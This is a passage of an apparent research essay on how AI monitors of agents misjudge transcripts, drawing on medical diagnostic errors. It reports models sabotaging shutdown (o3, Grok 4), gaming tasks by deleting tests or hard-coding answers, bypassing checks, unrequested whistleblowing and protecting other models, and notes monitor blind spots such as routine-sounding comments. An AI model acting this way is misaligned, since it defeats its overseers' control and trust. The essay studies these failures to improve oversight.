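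| Inability | The agent misunderstands what the test checks and wrongly concludes that it is obsolete | Asked separately what the test is for, the agent makes the same mistake, even when it has nothing to gain |
| Role-play or suspicion of being tested | The agent treats the job as a puzzle or a staged scene in which deletion is the expected move | The behaviour changes when the setting looks more real, with the same instructions and incentives |
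| Gaming the task | The agent deletes the test so that its work will appear to pass | The deletions become rarer as an honest repair gets easier, and the agent calls the same deletion wrong when another agent does it |
| Harmful goal | The test protects a safeguard, and removing it serves an aim beyond the task | The agent removes safeguards even when its task is finished, and its other actions serve the same aim |
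| Error by the monitor | The agent moved the test to another file, and the monitor took this for a deletion | The full record shows that the test still exists |

An error by the monitor is a sensible explanation to rule out first, because checking for one usually takes only another look at the record. Researchers who use models as judges also have to check for such errors. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) compared their judges' verdicts with their own and rewrote the judges' instructions until misclassifications were rare.

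The other six explanations can all produce the same transcript, so reading it more closely may not distinguish them. Most of the observations in the table require rerunning the case with one thing changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) calls this kind of investigation "model forensics" and argues that the cause determines the remedy. Suppose a model deletes code that monitors it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but if it meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter.

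The post lists ten cases in which investigators looked into alarming behaviour and found a less alarming cause. In one, Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only a certain tool, but used something else when that tool was corrupted. It stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted false and defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection (an attempt to hijack a model through the material it reads), which it had been trained to ignore.

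Some of the ten are less reassuring than the post suggests. The post reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, when asked to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, often hard-coded the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when it had to state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to report on itself, so the result doesn't show whether the cause was inability or gaming.

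A more careful investigation of the same model tested predictions that differed between the explanations. The task was to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit the change. The library already had many type errors, which blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs the model worked around the check instead of fixing them. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never said that the errors should be left alone, though it sometimes should have if it honestly believed that.

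The investigators then looked for signs of concealment by letting the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. The model did not choose a narrower review after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, which they define as knowingly going against what the user wants. They also warned that the model might have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice.

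*Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper that includes this case, describes a general method in which investigators read the model's written reasoning to find hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. Elstein and colleagues described a similar process in doctors, but investigators of models have a large advantage because they can rerun the same case many times with one detail changed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

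A model's stated reasons are more useful for suggesting possible explanations than for deciding which one is correct. Aditya and Gerson (2026), in *Why did my model do that?*, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's pitch to investors. One of the files showed that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for example by adding a warning to the email. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

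No single cause explained the whistleblowing. Changes that addressed legal worries and investor protection had effects of about ten points each, and the rate came close to zero only when the investigators combined several changes. The arithmetic in the deleted-test example assumed that exactly one explanation was true. But patients can have two diseases at once, and an agent can delete a test partly because its instructions were vague and partly because the deletion made its work look finished. A monitor that has to name one cause will sometimes leave out the more important one.

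Aditya and Gerson also distinguish noticing that a setting looks artificial from working out what a test measures and behaving accordingly. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle at nearly the same rate whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test, which suggests that the suspicion was not causing the behaviour. A model can have a suspicion without writing it down, though, so this comparison could miss some of the effect.

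Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used the same approach on a much larger scale. They built 11 settings in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended replacing the model. They varied 12 features of those settings independently and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its action could change the outcome. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour.

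The strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between that goal and what people wanted, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. A developer writes three of those four in the instructions, so a monitor should read the instructions before it judges the action.

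A monitor that has to allow or block a command within seconds cannot run any of these experiments. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* places them at a later stage, when investigators follow up the most suspicious flags. To recreate an incident, investigators need at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files. Each investigation takes so much work that the monitor's false alarm rate has to be low. The monitor can rule out only some of the seven explanations. It should flag the action if gaming or a harmful goal remains probable enough to pass the flagging threshold, without waiting to find out which explanation is right.

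### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025, researchers disagreed about why some models had resisted being shut down. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had given models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut down its machine. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, and sometimes did so even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. News reports presented the results as signs of a survival instinct. TRT World (2025), for example, wrote in October that AI models might be developing a "survival drive".

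In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed a simpler cause: the user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which took priority. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of a similar environment they had built. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice.

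| What the model learned | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Only the shutdown notice, partway through the task | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown instruction only after it had finished the task | 100% |

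The third and fourth versions of the instructions also removed all resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini. Even with no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

The last row is the best evidence against a strong drive to survive. Such a drive would give a model as much reason to resist after the task as during it, whereas a drive only to finish the task would give it no reason to resist afterward. The replacement experiment is weaker evidence, because a model might have a drive to avoid being wiped and still obey a clear order.

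Gemini's reasoning suggests another candidate explanation, that the model may have failed to comply because it suspected it was being tested. In a third of the non-compliant runs of the original version, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. After an advance warning, fewer runs were non-compliant, but this possibility came up in 89% of them. Google DeepMind's researchers treat this as part of the confusion over instructions, but the two explanations call for different remedies. Clearer wording resolves a conflict between instructions, but a model that treats the task as a puzzle may interpret the same wording as another clue.

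Some of the apparent resistance was also a measurement error. Rajamanoharan and Nanda noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the notice because it thought doing nothing was how to accept the shutdown. Their strict rule counted those runs as non-compliant. They fixed this by telling the model to keep asking for the next problem, in the same message that gave shutdown priority. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore combines the effects of both instructions, and part of it may reflect models that were already trying to comply.

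Palisade had meanwhile tested its own clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. One OpenAI model, codex-mini, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Palisade also tried telling models that they would never run again, and resistance rose substantially in every model it tested with this warning. This seems to contradict the replacement experiment at Google DeepMind, but the model in that experiment had also been told that shutdown took priority. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction, so the increase could come from role-play as easily as from a wish to survive.

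Google DeepMind ran Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than its own wording. Its researchers took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on phrasing. They said neither set of results rules out a mild preference for self-preservation, which this environment is too noisy to measure.

Palisade's later work covered 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stronger wording, which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", brought Grok 4 down to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompts. The two accounts may describe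 different versions of the experiment, since Palisade put the instruction in the user's message in some runs and in the developer's in others. According to Live Science, Palisade considered survival behaviour and ambiguity and concluded that these "can't be the whole explanation".

The two sides agreed on more than the headlines suggested. One of Palisade's researchers later wrote that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade had never claimed it came from an overall motivation to survive. He disagreed that finding a prompt that removes the behaviour settles the question, because a determined researcher can find prompts that remove or produce almost any behaviour. It matters how hard someone had to search for the prompt, and he said Palisade had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

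Järviniemi and colleagues explain why the amount of searching matters. The first versions of their settings typically produced no bad behaviour, so they had to adjust them until some appeared. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that threatens a model until it misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. The drop is weak evidence that the threat was the cause, because they had tuned everything else to work with the threat in place, partly by luck, and almost any change would probably lower the rate. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

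People still disagree about how much to worry about a model's drive to finish its task. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong lesson. The reader thought the model had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, and that it allowed shutdown only because it gave explicit instructions higher priority. Since almost any goal is easier to reach while running, the same reasoning could appear in many other settings where nobody has thought to write such an instruction. One of the post's researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish the task at hand is different from protecting oneself whatever the task, and that the experiments give no additional evidence of the second. He considered the distinction important because developers can control the first kind by choosing the task and its limits.

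The evidence fits the researcher's narrower reading for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. It is less informative about Grok 4, which Google DeepMind did not test and which resisted shutdown much more persistently. Thorstad thinks the results for the other 12 models could even count against widespread resistance to shutdown. He adds that Palisade studied a single task in which resisting did no real harm. Assuming that ambiguity also explains Grok 4's behavior would be premature closure, as was attributing the first results to a survival drive.

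### Keeping a monitor's list complete

The seven explanations in the table are too few. Both sides of the shutdown dispute accept the drive to finish a task as an explanation, and it falls somewhere between ambiguous instructions and gaming. Aditya and Gerson traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the investigators had written for it. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or might be generally averse to harming other agents. A monitor with a fixed list would probably have classified each of these cases under the closest explanation on the list.

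The Berlin students' results suggest that a content checklist will help a monitor only to the extent that the list is complete. Training may similarly narrow what a monitor looks for, as it did when Yang and colleagues trained one on insecure code.

An obvious precaution is to add an entry for "other". The students with the incomplete list had something similar, since they knew the list might lack the answer and were told to add their own diagnoses. They still did no better than the controls. An "other" entry may help a monitor more if the monitor assigns it some probability. The monitor could then send a case to a person when "other" becomes probable enough, without having to guess the unlisted cause. If "other" has no probability of its own, the result will be the same as in the deleted-test calculation without gaming.

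Developers could test this with an experiment like the one in Berlin. They would need transcripts for which investigators have established the cause. One monitor would get a list that includes the true cause, a second the same list without it, a third the incomplete list plus an "other" entry, and a control no list. If the "other" entry works, the third monitor should miss only slightly more than the first. The test would also need benign transcripts to show how many false alarms the entry adds.

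Incidents are the best source of new entries. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its pre-release checks had not revealed the severe misalignment behind several cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved. One is a hacking exercise misconfigured so that no solution exists within the permitted scope, which combines an environment fault with an opportunity to break the rules. These tests evaluate the agent, but the same incidents could also add entries to a monitor's list.

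OpenAI looks for unforeseen failures in ordinary use by having reasoning models study how users react. This assumes that people show signs of dissatisfaction even when they haven't noticed what went wrong. The method will probably work better for chat than for an agent that runs for hours without anyone watching.

To see whether such additions keep up, a developer could check if the cause of each newly investigated incident was already on the list the day before. If the share of causes already listed stays low, the list is a poor basis for a confident verdict of benign.

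Longer lists also have drawbacks. The list of 17 diagnoses added roughly one minute to a three-minute case in Berlin, and lists of diagnoses made Shimizu's students worse on easy cases. Most of what a monitor reads is easy and benign, so it may do better to use the full list only for actions that a quick first check has flagged. Kämmer and colleagues suggest testing shorter lists that update with each new piece of information, which would suit a monitor that reads a transcript one step at a time.

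## Ending the search for evidence too soon

Even a complete list of explanations is of little use if the monitor stops searching before it finds the evidence to tell them apart. Radiologists have studied this error for more than 50 years. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) describes a seven-year-old boy whose elbow hurt after a fall. His radiologist found two subtle fractures on the X-rays but missed a dislocation in the same joint.

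### Missed second findings

Radiologists call search satisficing "satisfaction of search". To measure it, researchers have to show that readers who missed a second finding would have noticed it if the first had not been there. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna. Instead of X-rays, they used photographs of dense forest with half-transparent faces hidden in them. Each scene had three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face, or both.

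The radiologists found the faint face 68.5% of the time when it was alone, but only 50.0% of the time when the scene also contained the obvious one. When they missed the faint face, they also stopped sooner if they had found the obvious one. They spent about 21 seconds on those scenes, including the time they took to report the obvious face, compared with about 32 seconds on scenes where they found nothing. The same pattern appeared among 60 people with no training in radiology. Those who searched for longer after their first find missed fewer second faces.

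It is less clear that early stopping causes radiologists to miss abnormalities on real X-rays. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, had 20 radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an artificial nodule added. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but it did not make them worse at detecting those abnormalities or shorten their reading time. A review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, cites an eye-tracking study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. This may be why telling people where to look has not solved the problem. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016), radiologists worked through a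 spoken checklist as they read, and the added nodule still made them reluctant to report other findings.

Someone who misses a second finding may have stopped looking, or may have looked at it without recognising it. Developers can tell these errors apart more easily in a monitor that opens files on request, because they can check a log to see which files it opened.

A monitor can also stop early after finding something suspicious. It might flag a password that the agent left in the code and miss that the agent also deleted a test. Adamo and colleagues report that people miss fewer second targets if the first one disappears once they have found it. Developers could similarly remove the flagged passage and have the monitor read the rest again. This may not help a model, because the usual explanation is that the first target occupies people's limited working memory.

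### Models that have to ask for evidence

Most medical benchmarks for AI models supply the whole case at once, so they can't show whether a model would have looked for the evidence itself. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, built a benchmark called OncoRounds to test this. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. In every round, a model could request one piece of information at a time, such as a scan or a biopsy, until it decided to commit to a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

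| | Round 1: outpatient visit | Round 2: hospital tests | Round 3: detailed pathology and genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Overall score | 58% | 55% | 51% |

Skipping some tests is often sensible, but in the last round, models left molecular and genetic results unread, and these often determine treatment in these cancers. Some models asked for only one or two items before answering.

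Models that obtained more of the available data scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. But a stronger model may both ask better questions and know more medicine, so this comparison between models does not show how much a given model would improve if made to ask for more.

In 323 runs the first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of them (65.6%) it was still wrong or partly right in the third. Anchoring could account for some of this, but the standard for a fully right answer also rose from round to round. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone-marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia in the third, but got only partial credit because they left out the exact subtype and risk group. Many late errors were omissions like this, which also explain much of why 156 of the 307 diagnoses that were right at first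 were not fully right by the end. A model that leaves out the subtype may well have stopped looking too soon, but it has not anchored on the wrong disease.

The models also differed enormously. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

Reasoning that read well did not guarantee a right answer. For the 17 models that revealed their full reasoning, Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 score it on a scale that teachers use for clinical reasoning. It rated 91% of the traces as high quality, whereas the average accuracy of all 32 models was 56%. The correlation between reasoning quality and accuracy was 0.56, so good reasoning was a moderately useful sign of a right answer. The paper's abstract overstates the case when it describes reasoning quality as "decorrelated" from accuracy.

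Claude Opus 4.6 also searched the traces for cognitive errors and marked at least one in only 8.8% of them. Search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring were the most common. The figure is low partly because the researchers measured incomplete work-ups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses separately and didn't count them as cognitive errors. But it also suggests that early stopping is hard to detect by reading someone's reasoning. An argument can be sound on the evidence it mentions, and a reader who sees only the argument may not think of a test that nobody ordered. A developer who wants to know whether a monitor stops too early should count what it opened as well as read its explanation.

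### Answering when no answer is right

A model can also close prematurely when there is nothing more to look up, by choosing the best available answer when it should abstain. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and AfriMed-QA. They removed the right option from half the questions. The instructions always allowed the models to abstain, and a second "safety" version required them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

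The table shows how often each model chose an option when none was right.

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

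On average, the models answered about 70% of these impossible questions under the ordinary prompt and 48% under the safety prompt. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also became less accurate on the questions that did have a right answer. Under the safety prompt, a model needs more confidence to answer any question, so it is less likely to answer both when the right option is missing and when that option is there but the model is only fairly sure of it. Grok 3 presumably declined to answer some questions that it was only fairly sure of but would have gotten right.

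The other four models lost only one percentage point of accuracy on average. Whether the safety prompt is worth using depends on how common impossible questions are. They made up half the questions in the experiment. If they made up 1% of 10,000 questions, the prompt would prevent about 18 unfounded answers from a typical one of these four models, but it would also prevent about 99 right ones. It would then be worth using only if an unfounded answer did more than about five times as much harm as a missing right one.

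Handler and colleagues also gave the models 861 open-ended health questions, which physicians had sorted into types. Some lacked important context but contained no sign of danger, such as a question from someone with recurrent hand tremors. The models closed prematurely on 73% to 96% of these questions, compared with 5% to 36% of questions that also lacked context but described something potentially urgent. The researchers conclude that models react to explicit signs of risk but tend to overlook missing information when a case looks harmless.

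Part of that gap comes from the scoring. On low-risk questions, answering without asking for more information counted as premature closure. On urgent ones, giving advice without directing the patient to appropriate care did. A model that always recommended going to hospital and never asked a question would therefore score well on urgent questions and badly on low-risk ones. Some of the direct answers to low-risk questions may have been sensible, since a person with a minor complaint may prefer general information to a list of questions.

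### Newer models

Newer models have come out since both studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date, and someone should repeat the experiments on current models. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined much the same question in later models, using different tests.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,050 medical cases, one observation at a time. After each observation, a model could wait or choose a final diagnosis from a list of ten. Three other AI models had marked when the evidence became sufficient, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 37% of cases, and in 94% when it could reason at length before each decision. Six other models also answered earlier with reasoning than without. In the protein test by Filbry and colleagues, reasoning had made models' probabilities far more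 accurate. Reasoning may therefore help a model weigh the evidence it has without helping it judge whether it has enough.

The researchers also blocked every diagnosis that came before the evidence was sufficient, which forced the model to keep reading. Accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points on the cases that models had originally answered early. This is better evidence that early stopping causes errors than the correlation in OncoRounds, because the same model faced the same case with only the block added. But a developer could not use the block in practice, because it requires knowing when the evidence will be sufficient.

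Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11% of cases, but in 60% it never answered, even after seeing all the evidence.

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) tested models on accident reports and vehicle-defect investigations in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*. Many of these investigations had officially ended without a known cause. Models requested evidence from a file, then either closed the case or left it open and said what was missing. In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise cause could not be determined, but closed the case. It closed 17 of the 41 cases that investigators had left undetermined.

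The researchers then took cases with a known cause and removed the evidence behind the conclusion. Gemini still closed 93% of them, compared with 100% when the researchers removed the same amount of other evidence. GPT-6 Sol responded much more to the missing evidence, closing 35% compared with 83%. The comparison between the models favours GPT-6 Sol, because the researchers used its citations to decide which evidence to remove. Still, newer models do not all stop early, so developers would need to test the particular model they use as a monitor.

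### Quiet transcripts

None of these studies tested monitors of AI agents, but they suggest that a monitor is probably most likely to return "benign" too early when nothing in the transcript looks alarming. A command that deletes a database gives the monitor an obvious reason to investigate, but a tidy transcript with a short note about an obsolete test does not, even if the monitor hasn't opened the one file that would expose the problem.

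Two other studies make this more plausible. In *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), models that had only a partial record often gave a firm negative answer when the right answer was "unknown". A monitor that sees no sign of misbehaviour in part of a session could make the same mistake. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges had to find information missing from clinical notes. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, one judge that assessed each note as a whole caught only 16.5% of the omissions. Checking one fact at a time raised this to only about 22%.

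Anthropic's review of the cases that Claude Code's monitor missed suggests otherwise, since the monitor had identified the danger in most of them. But the review covered only overeager behaviour that someone or something had already noticed. Misbehaviour in transcripts without obvious warning signs is harder to collect, so a test set will probably contain too little of it.

Developers could test whether routine-sounding comments make a monitor stop looking for evidence sooner. They could take transcripts of known misbehaviour and rewrite the agent's comments to sound routine, leaving its actions and the files unchanged. If the monitor opens fewer files before reaching a verdict on the rewritten versions than on the originals, the change in tone is cutting its search short. Other cues, such as a hint about what the verdict should be, can have the same effect.

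Since most quiet transcripts really are benign, the practical problem is to find checks cheap enough to run when nothing looks wrong.

### Requiring some evidence before "benign"

One possible remedy is a minimum evidence requirement. For a deleted test, the software might reject a "benign" verdict unless the monitor had opened the file history and searched for the feature the test covered.

Such a rule can catch errors that don't show in the outcome. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical work. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A simple program that checked for the required steps caught 71% of all faults, a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The program also flagged nine of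 587 ordinary runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify the decision.

It matters a great deal which evidence the rule requires. Feng and colleagues built a system to prevent early diagnoses with two main parts. One is a reference guide, compiled from published case reports, to the findings that distinguish similar diseases. The other is an evidence check, in which a separate call to the same model reviews each proposed diagnosis and has to quote the patient's record exactly. They tested the parts separately on 200 cases, with these results for Qwen3.8-27B:

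| | Diagnosed too early | Never answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 52.5% | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| Evidence check only | 47.0% | 6.5% | 63.0% |
| Reference guide only | 19.5% | 0.5% | 72.0% |
| Both | 15.0% | 2.5% | 75.5% |

The guide accounted for most of the effect, and three other models showed the same pattern. With Claude Opus 4.8, the evidence check alone did reduce early diagnoses, from 28.5% to 9.0%, but the share of cases without an answer rose from 12.5% to 22.0%.

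This suggests that "make sure you have enough evidence" is a weak instruction for a monitor. It would probably help more to specify which observation distinguishes a benign clean-up from gaming, as in the table of explanations for odd behaviour. A developer could write such a guide for common actions.

A fixed requirement also has drawbacks. A monitor that has opened the two required files may treat the matter as settled and ignore a third. It can also open a file and fail to recognise what is in it, just as radiologists can look at an abnormality and not recognise it. The extra steps delay every action the rule covers. Some monitors cannot comply at all. Claude Code's monitor does not see the results of earlier commands, so it would need a different design to follow a rule that it must know whether the feature still exists. A fixed requirement is easiest to justify for actions that do serious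 damage or are hard to undo.

### A verdict of "cannot tell"

A monitor that can answer only "benign" or "misbehaviour" has to guess when the evidence supports neither. A third verdict, "cannot tell", lets it report that the evidence is insufficient. This verdict is most useful when the probability of misbehaviour lies between the two testing thresholds, where another look could still change the decision.

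A monitor's verdict has to affect what happens to the action. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents should sometimes decline, counts an abstention only if the agent explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that expresses doubt but still carries out the critical action has not abstained. By the same standard, a monitor that writes "this may need checking" but lets a deletion through has returned a verdict of "benign".

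A monitor that answers "cannot tell" should also name the missing evidence. If it writes "I cannot tell whether the feature still exists, because I have not seen the result of the search", the next reviewer knows what to look for, and software can often fetch the missing item without involving a person. Gemini 3.8 Flash left too few cases open in the accident study, but it usually described the missing evidence well when it did. Bi and colleagues trained a small model that left cases open much more readily, but it named specific missing evidence in only 32% of those cases.

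A monitor offered the third verdict may overuse it. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a benchmark of psychiatric cases that unfold over time, shows the tradeoff. Without an option to abstain, models made most of their diagnoses too early. Instructions that allowed abstention improved the timing of many diagnoses, but the models also missed many altogether.

Training can also make a model too reluctant to close cases. After learning from example investigations, the small model in the accident study left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open, but closed only 45% of those it should have closed. After further training that rewarded only correct decisions about whether to close a case, it closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left 85% of the undetermined ones open. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the written conclusion in every case, the model soon closed only 17%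 of the cases it should have closed. The training examples had to include open cases, because a version trained without them never left an undetermined case open.

A good score on such a test can also mislead. In the accident study, a rule that looked only at which kind of agency had written the report did about as well as the best models. Aviation accidents in the data mostly ended undetermined, while the transport and chemical-safety boards usually found a cause. A monitor could learn to answer "cannot tell" for every long transcript or every deleted file. Developers can check for this by making two versions of a case, one without the decisive file and one without an irrelevant file. The verdict should change to "cannot tell" in the first and stay the same in the second.

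Someone then has to review the open cases. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 actions a day and returns "cannot tell" on 1% of them. If each takes a person three minutes to review, that is 50 hours of work a day. If one action in 1,000 is misbehaviour and a fifth of the misbehaviour is among the open cases, reviewers will find one real problem for every 50 cases they read. These numbers are invented, but at any similar rate reviewers might start approving cases carelessly, as they do after too many false alarms. Fewer cases would reach them if the system first fetched the missing evidence automatically.

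### Watchful waiting and follow-up

Doctors often deal with uncertainty through watchful waiting, which means postponing treatment while checking at planned times whether the patient's condition has changed. For example, a doctor may hold off on antibiotics for a child's mild ear infection to see whether it clears up in two or three days, or may repeat a scan of a small lung nodule after several months. Waiting provides evidence in such cases because many infections clear up by themselves and cancers tend to grow.

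Waiting is safe only when the illness is unlikely to do serious harm before the next check. The Swiss patient with the red, swollen leg needed emergency surgery by the next morning, so a follow-up appointment a week later would have been too late. Waiting also helps only if someone acts on what the follow-up shows. In the brain-tumour case, the follow-up scans didn't help because nobody reopened the diagnosis. A follow-up plan should therefore state in advance which finding would reopen the case and who has to respond to it.

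A monitor could provisionally allow the test's deletion and check again when the session ends. It would reopen the case if the feature that the test covered is still in the program or has started to crash. This is reasonable because the user can restore the test from version history. The same approach would be reckless for an action that sends private data outside the company. The monitor would have to hold that action, and make the agent wait, until it had the missing evidence.

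OpenAI's monitor has some of the advantages of waiting because it reads sessions after they have ended. Its evidence includes what happened after each action, but it cannot prevent the actions. A combined system could block the few actions that are both uncertain and irreversible, and leave other uncertain actions for a second reading.

Second readings take more work than they may seem to, because the system has to keep a record of each open case and read the later part of the session with that case in mind. For long sessions, this could nearly double the monitor's work. Delay also makes some mistakes harder to fix. By the end of the day, the agent may have built several new features on code that the deleted test would have shown to be broken.

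## Early verdicts that change how later evidence is read

A second look is less useful when the person taking it already knows what the first person concluded. Hospital doctors normally do know. A triage nurse writes down the reason for a visit, a general practitioner suggests a diagnosis in a referral letter, and the next doctor reads both before examining the patient. Clinicians use the term "diagnostic momentum" for the way each person who receives a provisional diagnosis treats it as a little more certain than the last person did, although nobody has added any evidence. In the brain-tumour case, vasculitis started as a provisional diagnosis and was later recorded in the notes as an established one.

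An early verdict can change which evidence the next person looks for and how much weight they give to what they find. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) says anchoring mainly affects the weight. On this account, doctors interpret later findings relative to a triage label but don't search very differently because of it. But there is some evidence that labels also change what doctors look for.

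### Labels from triage and referral

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with congestive heart failure who were short of breath. Before the doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse had entered a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. The researchers measured how often doctors tested for a blood clot in the lung, which also causes breathlessness. They compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for differences between the patients.

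| | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

If nurses mentioned heart failure mainly when a clot was less likely, doctors would be right to test those patients less. The last row is evidence against this. The data are consistent with a clot risk up to about a fifth lower in the patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure, but doctors tested those patients a third less often.

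The evidence for delayed diagnosis is weaker because it rests on very few patients. Before adjustment, doctors found a clot during about two of the roughly 4,400 labelled visits, compared with about 11 expected at the rate in the other visits. The study is also observational. A patient who blames heart failure for their symptoms may say so to both the nurse and the doctor, and the nurse may have noticed swollen legs that are not recorded in the data. Ly and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

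An experiment can avoid these problems by assigning the labels at random. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave medical interns six invented referral letters. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two only described the complaint. The interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a right one and 1.42 with a wrong one. Their accuracy scores were 0.46, 0.57 and 0.51 respectively, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

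The suggestion shortened the list of alternatives without measurably harming the diagnosis. But the main analysis included only 39 interns, each with two cases per condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The interns also listed the alternatives after they had diagnosed all six cases, so the shorter lists may not match what they considered while diagnosing.

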